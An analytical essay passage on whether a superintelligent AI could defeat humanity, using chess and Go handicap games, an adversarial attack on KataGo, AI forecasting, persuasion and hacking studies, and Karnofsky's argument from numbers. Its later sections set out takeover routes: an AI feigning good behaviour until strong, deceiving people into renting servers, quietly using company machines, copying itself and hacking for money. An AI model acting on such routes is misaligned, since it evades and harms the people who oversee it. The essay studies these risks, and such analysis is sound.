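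Some of our culture is not written down. Grace mentions habits that people pick up by imitation, and the knowledge built into a factory, which even its owner may not be able to explain. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a piece published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that much of what organizations know is unwritten. This matters for war because weapons come from factories, and because Biddle's account of modern tactics implies that an army that has read the manual may still fight badly.

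Unwritten knowledge would slow an AI down, but probably not for good. The AI could question the engineers who run a factory, watch recordings of their work or hire them. Once one copy of the AI had learned the job, it could pass the skill to all the others, which no human apprentice can do.

Reading alone would give an AI only the knowledge that humans already share, which human armies can also use. To get ahead, it would have to make its own discoveries and keep them from its opponents. If Grace is right about the Manhattan Project, a single system slightly smarter than a person could not do this, but a million copies of it might.

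## Games against superhuman programs

Humans differ from chimpanzees in so many ways that we can't tell how much of our power over them comes from better thinking. Games make the effect of better thinking easier to study, because we can measure how much better a program plays than a person, then give the person extra resources until the two are evenly matched.

### Chess with missing pieces

A stronger chess player can "give odds" by starting without a piece. In 2020 a grandmaster with an extra knight could still beat a top program. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon describes playing a match on these terms against the program Komodo. He lost the first game after giving back the extra piece by mistake, but went on to win the match convincingly.

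The program Leela Chess Zero has since done much better. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary version of it at knight odds in March 2024. Nine months later Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, lost to a version trained specially for odds games. In the games with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, Navara scored 75 percent and Liang 20 percent, a swing of about 430 Elo points, though from only 16 games. The training had mostly improved Leela's ability to beat people from a losing position, which is a different skill from playing well in an even one.

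Later opponents included some of the best players in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura expected a rook to help much more than a knight had, and was surprised to lose again. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

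| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Human's starting time | Score, human first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes | 7–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes | 4.5–9.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin (rated 2473), 2025 | 60 minutes | 4.5–3.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana (world no. 2), 2025 | 3 minutes | 0.5–8.5 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes | 4.5–9.5 |
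| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem (average 2166), 2025 | 90 minutes | 9–22 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 in blitz), 2026 | 3 minutes | 20–14 |
| Queen | Online players rated over 3000 in one-minute chess | 1 minute | 83–363 |

Online games probably make Leela look somewhat too strong. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's fast pace even when they have time to think. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems by paying prize money for wins and draws. The humans still won only 5 of the 31 games.

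### What a rook is worth

We can use the Jerusalem games to convert a rook into rating points. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives Leela 18 wins, 8 draws and 5 losses, which is 22 points to the humans' 9. Turning the Elo formula around gives Leela a lead of

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{22}{9} \approx 155$$

points over opponents who averaged 2166, so without a rook it played like someone rated about 2321. The best programs rate around 3550 with all their pieces. The missing rook therefore cost about 1,230 points. Without the handicap, the same players should have scored about one point in every 2,900 games.

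This is a rough estimate. Programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so a program's 3550 may not be quite equivalent to a human's 3550. Leela also took only a few seconds per move, and many of its opponents were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings.

The value of an extra piece also depends on the player's skill. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela odds project. He thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Children lose pieces by accident so often that one more or less hardly matters. So humanity's head start in factories and armies would be worth less than it looks if people used it badly, for example by failing to coordinate or noticing an attack too late.

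titotal, an amateur rated about 1100, also played against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops the games were about even, but with an extra rook it took some 50 games to win one. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome.

That conclusion seems right, but the queen result makes the limit look lower than it is. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, while the odds version of Leela looks for positions that people tend to misplay. According to the Leela project, a player needs nearly international master strength to break even with it at queen odds in blitz. An amateur who can beat one superhuman program with an extra queen would therefore lose badly to another that was trained to play at those odds.

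### Stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. Two stones are worth about 18 points of territory, and professionals often win by one or two points.

In January 2018, the International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap* reported that Tencent's program Fine Art had given professionals a two-stone handicap in 34 games and won 30 of them. One of the players it beat was Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo without a handicap the year before. Professionals need more stones when they have little time. In seven fast games tallied in *Code Name* (xela, 2026), a program gave professionals three to six stones, and the professionals won four of the games.

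The most serious match came in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, took a two-stone handicap against the program KataGo. Shin lost the first game but won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The rules helped him. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that the organizers had probably also turned off the mode in which KataGo plays more aggressively against weaker opponents.

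Shin's approach in the second game resembled titotal's at chess. A chess player who is ahead should trade pieces to leave fewer ways to go wrong. A player who starts with 39 points of material against 30 and trades off all the bishops and knights has 27 against 18, so a 30 percent lead grows to 50 percent. Shin filled a corner of the board early with a long, complicated sequence of moves that he had memorized. Morse says that Shin had learned the correct moves from KataGo, and that KataGo's training gave it no way to account for a human having learned them in advance.

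In both games, the side with more resources and less skill did best by simplifying the contest. If that carries over to a conflict with an AI, people would do better to use their advantage early and directly, for example by cutting power to its data centers, than to allow a long struggle. But simplifying is harder against an opponent that expects it. Leela avoids exchanges when it is behind, and everyone who beat it in Jerusalem played with at least 97 percent accuracy, according to Stockfish's analysis.

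### Headroom

How much a superintelligence could gain in a game depends on the game's headroom, the room for improvement above the best human level. Morse thinks Go has little room for improvement left above KataGo, because the best programs can barely beat each other. He estimates that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than one full stone (about 14 points), and probably by no more than 7 or 8 points.

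If he is right, the best human is about two stones below today's programs, and the programs are less than one stone below perfection. In a slow game, a system a thousand times cleverer than KataGo could give Shin perhaps one more handicap stone than KataGo can. It might give him more if it learned which mistakes he tends to make, since the best move against a person sometimes differs from the best move against a perfect player.

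Chance can also limit headroom. Suppose a coin toss decides 30 percent of games. The best possible player then wins at most 85 percent of the time, which is a lead of about 300 Elo points. If chance limited war in the same way, the levelling-off curve from earlier would be the right one.

But chance matters less over a long series. A side with a 60 percent chance of winning each of 101 separate engagements has about a 98 percent chance of winning most of them. War falls somewhere between a single toss and a long series, because a side can recover from some defeats while others end the war.

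In chess, headroom depends partly on the starting position. Two perfect players would probably draw from the normal one, so the strongest programs draw many of their games against each other. A player who starts without a knight should always lose to perfect play, and Leela can win from that position only when its opponent makes mistakes. The handicap a superintelligence could overcome would likewise depend on both its own ability and how many mistakes its opponents made.

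### A blind spot in KataGo

People have also beaten KataGo without extra stones. Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). That program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it played poor Go by ordinary standards.

The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save, even though a decent amateur could have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help.

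KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them. One new attacker won 91 percent of its games against the version the developers had retrained. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring.

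Morse says the original trick no longer works, that it played no part in Shin's victory, and that KataGo probably has other weaknesses that would be harder for people to understand. These weaknesses also make Morse's estimate of the headroom in Go less certain. Close games between programs trained in similar ways may be the result of shared blind spots rather than near-perfect play.

This result is the best evidence from games that a superhuman system can lose to people at its own specialty. It shows that a system can perform very well on average and still make a gross error that an amateur can exploit. A superintelligence might also have such errors, which nobody would know about until someone looked for them.

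But finding the error required conditions that a war would not offer. The researchers' program could play KataGo repeatedly, and the copy it played against did not learn from its losses. People fighting an AI would need a copy of it to practice on, or some other way to test it safely beforehand. They would also need the AI to repeat its mistake, whereas a human player who lost to the same trick three times would at least start to avoid rings.

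### StarCraft and Hoel's argument

Chess and Go are simple compared with war. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that intelligence matters less as games become more complicated. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he first imagines a chess player 100 times smarter than any human who has only a king and pawns. Almost anyone could beat that player. He then turns to StarCraft, in which both players gather resources and build armies at the same time, and each sees only what is near their own units. Hoel thinks great human players with a 30-second head start would probably beat a superintelligence consistently, because noise makes predictions worse and numbers and position count for more.

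The last game in the essay is "Conquer the World", in which one agent has to beat everyone else. Hoel compares this to a StarCraft game in which the superintelligence has one worker and humans have bases all over the map. No strategy would win it consistently, so intelligence would not help.

Hoel is clearly right that such positions exist, and the chess results support this. But the results also suggest that people are bad at guessing where a position becomes hopeless. Few players in 2020 would have expected a program without a rook to beat Nakamura.

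Another problem is that the StarCraft claim is a guess, and experience with similar games suggests the opposite. A commenter on titotal's essay notes that the built-in opponents in strategy games often receive large amounts of extra resources at higher difficulty settings, and that skilled people beat them anyway. In these cases the human is the smarter side and wins a complicated game with fewer resources.

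DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-known attempt to build a superhuman StarCraft player. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Those versions could view the whole visible map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. A version that had to use the camera then lost a live game to MaNa, who kept landing troops behind its army so that it turned back instead of attacking. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported that a later version, with limits on its camera and speed, ranked above 99.8 percent of players on the official server.

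These results neither confirm nor refute Hoel. Both sides started equal in DeepMind's matches, so the matches don't show what a 30-second delay would do. AlphaStar was also not far enough above the best humans to represent a superintelligence. StarCraft II was harder for a machine to dominate than Go, where AlphaGo had beaten the best human player two years earlier. But DeepMind stopped at a high human level and didn't establish how much better a program could play.

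*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* is a published reply to a different essay by Hoel, about whether one mind can be good at everything. Hoel argues there, and again in the StarCraft essay, that getting better at one kind of thinking makes a mind worse at others. The reply accepts that nothing can be best at every task, but argues that a dangerous AI only needs to be better at the tasks that give it control over the world. It adds that evolution had to fit human brains through the birth canal and run them on very little energy, while engineers have no such limits. It also points out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, the opposite of what Hoel's trade-offs predict.

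The reply covers resources in much less depth. It accepts that raw materials and the slow pace of the physical world could hold a young AI back, then sets the issue aside. A commenter on Hoel's StarCraft essay comes closer to answering it. Hoel asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather, and the commenter replies that it could choose a plan that works in any weather. Cortés conquered Mexico even though he could not have predicted much of what happened there.

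"Conquer the World" also assumes that the superintelligence stays alone and that everyone else is already playing against it. No one has won under those conditions, including the conquistadors. A sensible AI would try to gain allies, money and copies of itself before people realized there was a contest. Hoel's argument is much stronger for an AI that people catch early, when it has no helpers or machines of its own.

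### Speed

Narayanan and Kapoor think games mislead us because speed matters more in them than in most real tasks. Leela's results at rook odds show how large this effect can be. Its performance rating was about 2909 against leading grandmasters who had three minutes plus two seconds a move, but about 2321 in Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved quickly in both, so the extra time was worth nearly 600 rating points to the humans, or roughly half a rook.

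Diplomats, weapons designers and staff officers planning a campaign often have weeks to think, so a fast machine would have a smaller advantage over them than its blitz results suggest. Missile defense and hacking are more like blitz chess.

Speed explains only part of the programs' lead. Shin could think for five hours against KataGo's 20 seconds a move and still took a two-stone handicap. Morse thinks Shin was the better calculator in that match. He thinks KataGo's strength was judging which of two very different positions was better, and a person can't always make up for poor judgment by thinking longer.

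### What games leave out

Chess players can see every piece, whereas in war each side has to act without knowing much of what the other has. This would limit a superintelligence, because even a perfect reasoner can't work out a submarine's position from facts that don't reveal it. But a superintelligence could also hide its own preparations, and titotal counts secret information among the things that favor the more intelligent side.

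Chess also has no alliances, and its pieces never change sides the way soldiers and governments do. All the world's militaries could join forces against an AI, which would be a far greater handicap for it than playing without a queen. Or the AI could persuade some of them to fight for it, which is how Cortés overcame similar odds.

In a war, whoever already has the factories has an advantage in production. A chess player can move a piece just by deciding to, but an AI that has designed a better drone still has to get thousands of them built. Meanwhile, it depends on buildings that people can attack. titotal gives the example of a missile traveling toward a server farm at 800 kilometers an hour, which would be hard to stop with intelligence alone.

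Invention is the largest advantage for the better thinker that chess leaves out. However well Leela plays, it can't design a new piece, so its opponents always know what every piece can do. In war, a side can introduce a weapon that its enemy has never seen, as the British did with the tank in 1916. If chess allowed this, the extra rook would be worth much less, because the better thinker could invent something stronger during the game.

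Real opponents can also change the rules. A superintelligence that was losing a war could try to break into the enemy's communications, bribe a general or offer a treaty it meant to break. People could change them too, by switching the computers off. Blass (2025) reported in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that an international master had lost 169 of 177 recent games to Leela at knight odds. In the same discussion, Kaufman reported that Leela's only loss in about 500 games was a forfeit, when a Windows update restarted its computer.

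## Present AI systems against human opponents

War requires skills that no board game tests, such as predicting what a foreign government will do next, persuading officers to change sides and breaking into the enemy's computers. Researchers have now tested AI systems on all three. The results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

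They reasoned that chance affects such things so much that the best people are already close to the limit. If so, even a superintelligence would have little advantage in two skills that a conqueror needs.

### Forecasting

In forecasting, AI has caught up with the best people but has not clearly passed them. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) found that the leading models did better than the human crowd but much worse than superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that one ranked above their median on questions from prediction markets. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions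 in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged that the very best people were still slightly ahead and expected AI to catch up in about six months. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price that came with the question.

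The forecasting half of the prediction has held up so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, counts the prediction among claims that are already false or soon will be, but it is too early to call the forecasting half false. Still, parity is weak evidence of a limit at the human level, because AI systems went from well behind people to roughly level with them in about a year and may be on their way to overtaking them. The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 would have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters, and researchers have since found individuals and teams who do better. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example. Dominus's finding that even the best systems could not improve on the market is better evidence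 for a limit than parity is.

An AI that only matches superforecasters could still be useful in a war, because many governments don't listen to any superforecasters. Putin's officials, for example, told him what he wanted to hear about Ukraine.

### Persuasion

On average, AI persuades people about as well as other people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favor, which could easily be due to chance. With a difference that size, a random person who heard from an AI would be persuaded more than a random person who heard from a human about 50.6 percent of the time.

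That average covers very different experiments. The model, the subject and the design of the conversation together explained about 82 percent of the variation between studies, although this figure is uncertain because there were so few studies. An AI that matches humans on average might still be well ahead of them in some settings.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the prediction. People took an online quiz and earned a bonus for correct answers. Some chatted with a persuader, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them toward a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders could also earn a bonus for succeeding.

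Two other experiments involved political opinions. Francesco Salvi, one of the same researchers, had also led a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. The model did clearly better than people only when it had personal information about its opponent, such as age and political leaning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published a much larger study in *Science* in December 2025. It compared 19 models but was mainly about what makes a model persuasive. The most persuasive versions filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

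| Study | Participants | Cost of being persuaded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | 1,242 | The bonus, if the advice was wrong | The AI got its way 67.5% of the time, human persuaders 59.9% |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | None | With personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds of agreement by 81% compared with a human |
| AI Security Institute | 76,977 | None | The most persuasive setup moved opinions by 15.9 points out of 100 |

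We can put the quiz result on the Elo scale by treating each attempt at persuasion as a game against the quiz taker. The AI's odds of success were 67.5 to 32.5, or 2.08, and the human persuaders' odds were 1.49. The ratio is 1.39, which corresponds to a lead of

$$400\,\log_{10} 1.39 \approx 57$$

points. The best chess programs lead the best humans by around 700. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than ordinary people with a reason to try, but not by the kind of margin that makes a contest hopeless. The human persuaders were not professionals either, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people. On the other hand, the model dates from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

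The AI was also better at misleading people. When it argued for wrong answers, it lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points relative to people who took the quiz alone. Human persuaders lowered it by about 8 points. But the AI's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, perhaps because people got used to its style.

Quiz takers who believed the AI lost money, but they didn't know they would, so it is unclear whether this counts as persuading people against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that being persuaded in earlier tests cost people nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity, so we can learn little from them about whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. None of the experiments in the table shows whether it could, and researchers could hardly run one in which an AI tries to get a soldier to open the gates of a base.

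But a conqueror often doesn't need people to knowingly act against their interests. The Herero who trusted the German "peace patrols" thought they were saving themselves. Such deception is closer to the quiz than to the harder cases, and the AI did better than people in the quiz.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave open how to treat small human limitations such as impatience. If an AI persuaded more people only because it never got tired of talking to them, that might not refute their prediction, but it would still help the AI in a war.

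An AI could also talk to many more people at once. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 turns an official into a collaborator. A human recruiter who holds 1,000 conversations a year can expect one recruit a decade. An AI that is no more persuasive but holds a million conversations a year can expect 100 recruits a year, and raising its odds by 39 percent brings that to 139. These numbers are invented, but in any similar example the number of conversations matters far more than the difference in skill. Nearly a million people would also refuse each year, and any of them might report the AI.

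### Negotiation and wargames

The board game Diplomacy combines persuasion with war. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. Players need allies to get far, but any ally can break a promise. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored more than twice their average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

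Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues examined two dozen further games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They found that Cicero usually won despite being weaker than people at deception and persuasion, and attributed its success mostly to strategy. This is some evidence that better planning can win a contest of alliances even without being better at persuasion. But the game is a limited guide to fighting a superintelligence, because all seven players start with similar forces and nobody can invent a weapon or leave the board.

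Studies of newer models mostly test them against each other. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition for *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents did better on every main measure, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Textbooks on human negotiation already recommend much of this, so the competition gives no sign of a superhuman way of bargaining, although agents following human-written instructions might not have shown one.

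Bargaining skill can also achieve only a limited amount before a war. In Fearon's model, the best possible negotiator can get at most *c* + *k* more than the worst, where *c* and *k* are the two sides' costs of fighting. With the costs in the earlier example, that is a tenth of the territory. A negotiator who could mislead the other side about who would win might get much more. If an AI convinced a government that resistance was hopeless, it could prevail even if it lacked the means to win a war.

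Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested threats and deception in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models often signaled one intention and acted on another, and they reasoned at length about what the opponent believed. At least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to back down, and no model gave in, however badly it was losing.

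*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models then played the same roles. The models broadly agreed with the experts but were sometimes more aggressive. The two groups never played against each other, so the study doesn't show which would have won.

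Even if an AI beat a team of generals in a wargame, the result would be hard to interpret, because the designers decide in advance what each move achieves, based on what people already believe about war. A program could win by learning the designers' assumptions, much as Leela learned which positions people misplay. A plan better than anything the designers had thought of might also score badly, because the rules would not reward it. Wargames can show how models behave in a crisis, including whether they escalate, but they are poor evidence about how much better than people an AI could fight.

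### Breaking into a network

Hacking tests avoid part of this problem, because the computers determine whether an attack works. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the most demanding one so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to design and secure, and it is the hardest the institute has built. The institute had left a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but it left none in this one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

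Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The model formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built some of its own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. If the model's true success rate under these conditions were below 78 percent, it would achieve 12 successes in a row less than 5 percent of the time.

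The conditions favored the attacker. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was monitoring it or responding, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version of the model. A setup error also let the model start with more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. It had no login credentials, but its position was like that of an intruder who already had a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. We therefore can't tell whether the model could have stayed hidden, kept its access or done lasting damage against people trying to stop it.

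The test also included no human attackers, so it doesn't measure how AI attackers compare with human ones. Some news reports compared the model's quickest run, about five hours, with the five months it took to build the network. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build it.

Real targets have been harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, used real software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category. In actual attacks, AI has so far mostly made familiar methods cheaper and faster. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited a new weakness.

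Hacking still matters more to the argument about superintelligence than its share of ordinary warfare suggests, because it needs no factories or soldiers. An AI that is good at hacking can turn its skill directly into money, information and computing power. At $168 a run, attacking 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. An AI would only need more computers to attack them all at once, while few governments employ enough skilled people to do so.

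### Holden Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He sets aside the question of why they would want to.

His estimate starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever trains the first system that can do anything a person can do at a computer will then own the machines to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy, working at about the pace of a person, needs 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the system could run

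$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8}$$

copies for a year. That is more than 300 million, or about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. It is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so each copy could do the work of about four people with 40-hour jobs.

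Karnofsky takes both figures from a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036, and both are very uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 32 million copies. If training took only a thousandth as much computing power, there would be about 320,000, which is closer to a large company than to a rival civilization. These numbers could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on the computers they had.

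People could switch the computers off, so the AIs would need some that people could not easily reach. Karnofsky suggests that they might pay or deceive human allies into renting servers for them, or appear to do their normal work while using a company's machines for something else. They would behave well until they were strong enough, as rebels often do before a revolution. Keeping the number of AIs small might not help much either. Carl Shulman, another researcher, describes the result as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," because the world would be full of computers that a single escaped AI could use to copy itself.

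The most important assumption is that AI systems would coordinate. Copies of one model might share aims more closely than any human army has, and they would not desert over a chief's love affair, as Titokowaru's army apparently did. Systems from rival companies might cooperate less readily. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. This shows that AI agents can attack people without being asked to, but joining forces against humanity would be a much larger step. Copies would also share weaknesses. A trick that worked on one copy of KataGo worked on all of them, and a flaw found in one AI soldier would likewise be present in all 300 million copies.

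A bigger problem is that the 300 million copies would have no bodies. Occupying the world might take 160 million troops or robots, and the copies could supply only the minds. They also could not speed up research in proportion to their numbers. A thousand times as many people would not have finished the Manhattan Project in a day, because uranium takes time to enrich. Running the copies faster would not shorten that wait.

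Karnofsky's argument is therefore more convincing about how AIs could gain money, influence and computing power than about how they would then beat an army. If he is right about the first part, the size of the cognitive gap matters less than both sides suppose. Sceptics try to show that no AI could be much better than humans at forecasting, persuasion and war, but people could still be in danger from a very large number of human-level opponents. On Karnofsky's argument, people who fear AI also don't need to show how far above us a superintelligence would be, though they often put most of their effort into this.

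If AIs had minds about as capable as ours, as Karnofsky's do, the narrow-range argument would no longer rule out wars between humans as a comparison. The side with more people won most of those wars, though it often failed to govern afterwards. The number of AIs would depend on how many chips they could use, and governments can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence.
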